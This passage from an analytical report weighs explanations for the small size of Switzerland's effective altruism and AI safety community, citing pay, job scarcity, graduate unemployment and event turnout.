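EA Switzerland also blames a culture that values security. It argues that its members could take more risks than most people because they tend to have savings and a fallback. It puts the average disposable income in Switzerland at CHF 6,706 a month in 2021. Yet members may underestimate how much risk they can take and stay in safe jobs.

Swiss cultural caution is hard to reconcile as an explanation with how international the community is. People who have moved to a new country are presumably less cautious than average, and most of them did not grow up in Swiss culture. They may become more cautious after they settle, but a good salary would explain that about as well as culture does.

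In ICTjournal's report, Raphael Tobler, president of the Swiss Startup Association, says that a lack of capital and appetite for risk pushes some AI companies to Silicon Valley. That is mostly a problem with investors. Many ETH graduates do start companies, which is much riskier than taking a funded fellowship.

Finding a first job has also become harder. Among people with a master's degree in a technical subject, unemployment a year after graduation rose from 2.1% in 2023 to 4.8% in 2025, according to Netzwoche's *Erwerbslosenquote unter IT-Studienabsolventen verdoppelt sich* (2026). For computing graduates of universities of applied sciences, it rose from 3% to 6.4% in two years. This might make a graduate like Jonas accept the first secure offer. It might also make a fellowship more attractive, because a graduate without a job offer gives up less by doing a fellowship. A fellowship would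 also provide experience, and more than 85% of technology and computing graduates who described their difficulties in finding work mentioned a lack of it.

Before 2024 these graduates found work easily, so unemployment can't explain why the community was small then. The argument that caution was a separate cause therefore relies mostly on organisers' impressions.

### Which explanations matter most?

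The pay gap is the best-documented explanation, but the shortage of safety jobs probably matters more, because the Bay Area has a large community despite its high pay. The table lists the explanations in order of probable importance.

| Explanation | Data | What depends on impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Too few safety employers and mentors | Moves to London by the fellowship and the Effective Altruism Foundation | How many individuals left the field or the country for this reason |
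| High pay at technology companies | Salary reports and job adverts | How many people turned down AI safety work because of pay |
| Turnover of students and volunteers | A high share of students in the 2024 survey | How much each departure sets a group back |
| Settled residents who won't move | Foreign residents' wish to stay | Whether EA Switzerland's members refuse jobs abroad |
| Caution about career risk | Graduate unemployment, which could work either way | Nearly all of it |
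| High living costs, apart from the pay gap | Funding per fellow, which points the other way | Projects that never started and lost remote jobs |

The top two are hard to separate. A new institute in Zurich with ten research posts at CHF 75,000 might fill them with graduates from abroad and persuade nobody to leave Google. At CHF 130,000 it could recruit some of Google's engineers, but the same budget would pay for only five or six posts.

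Swiss donors could ease both problems by paying for local posts, but there is little sign of this so far.

### Will it stay small?

More than 350 people applied to the 2025 conference in Zurich, and organisers offered a wide range of events in 2026. This suggests that more than a handful of people in Switzerland are interested. But the conference attracted participants from across Europe, so the number of applications doesn't measure Swiss demand.

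Event calendars are even weaker evidence. In 2026 EA Switzerland advertised weekly online co-working, a reading circle, help with preparing for EA Global in London and a workshop on emotional regulation. EA Zurich's calendar included a Basel group's video discussion on AI and biology and EA Switzerland's monthly meetup, so adding up the calendars would count some events twice. A busy calendar may also only mean that the same people are attending more events.

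Some of the growth may also have little to do with Switzerland. *CEA is growing again* reports that engagement with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes rose by 20 to 25% worldwide in 2025, after moderate falls in 2023 and 2024. The falls coincided with CHERI's last summer in Geneva and its move to London, so those years were a poor time to judge how large a Swiss community could become. A group of 200 would have to gain 40 to 50 members in a year to match the worldwide rise.
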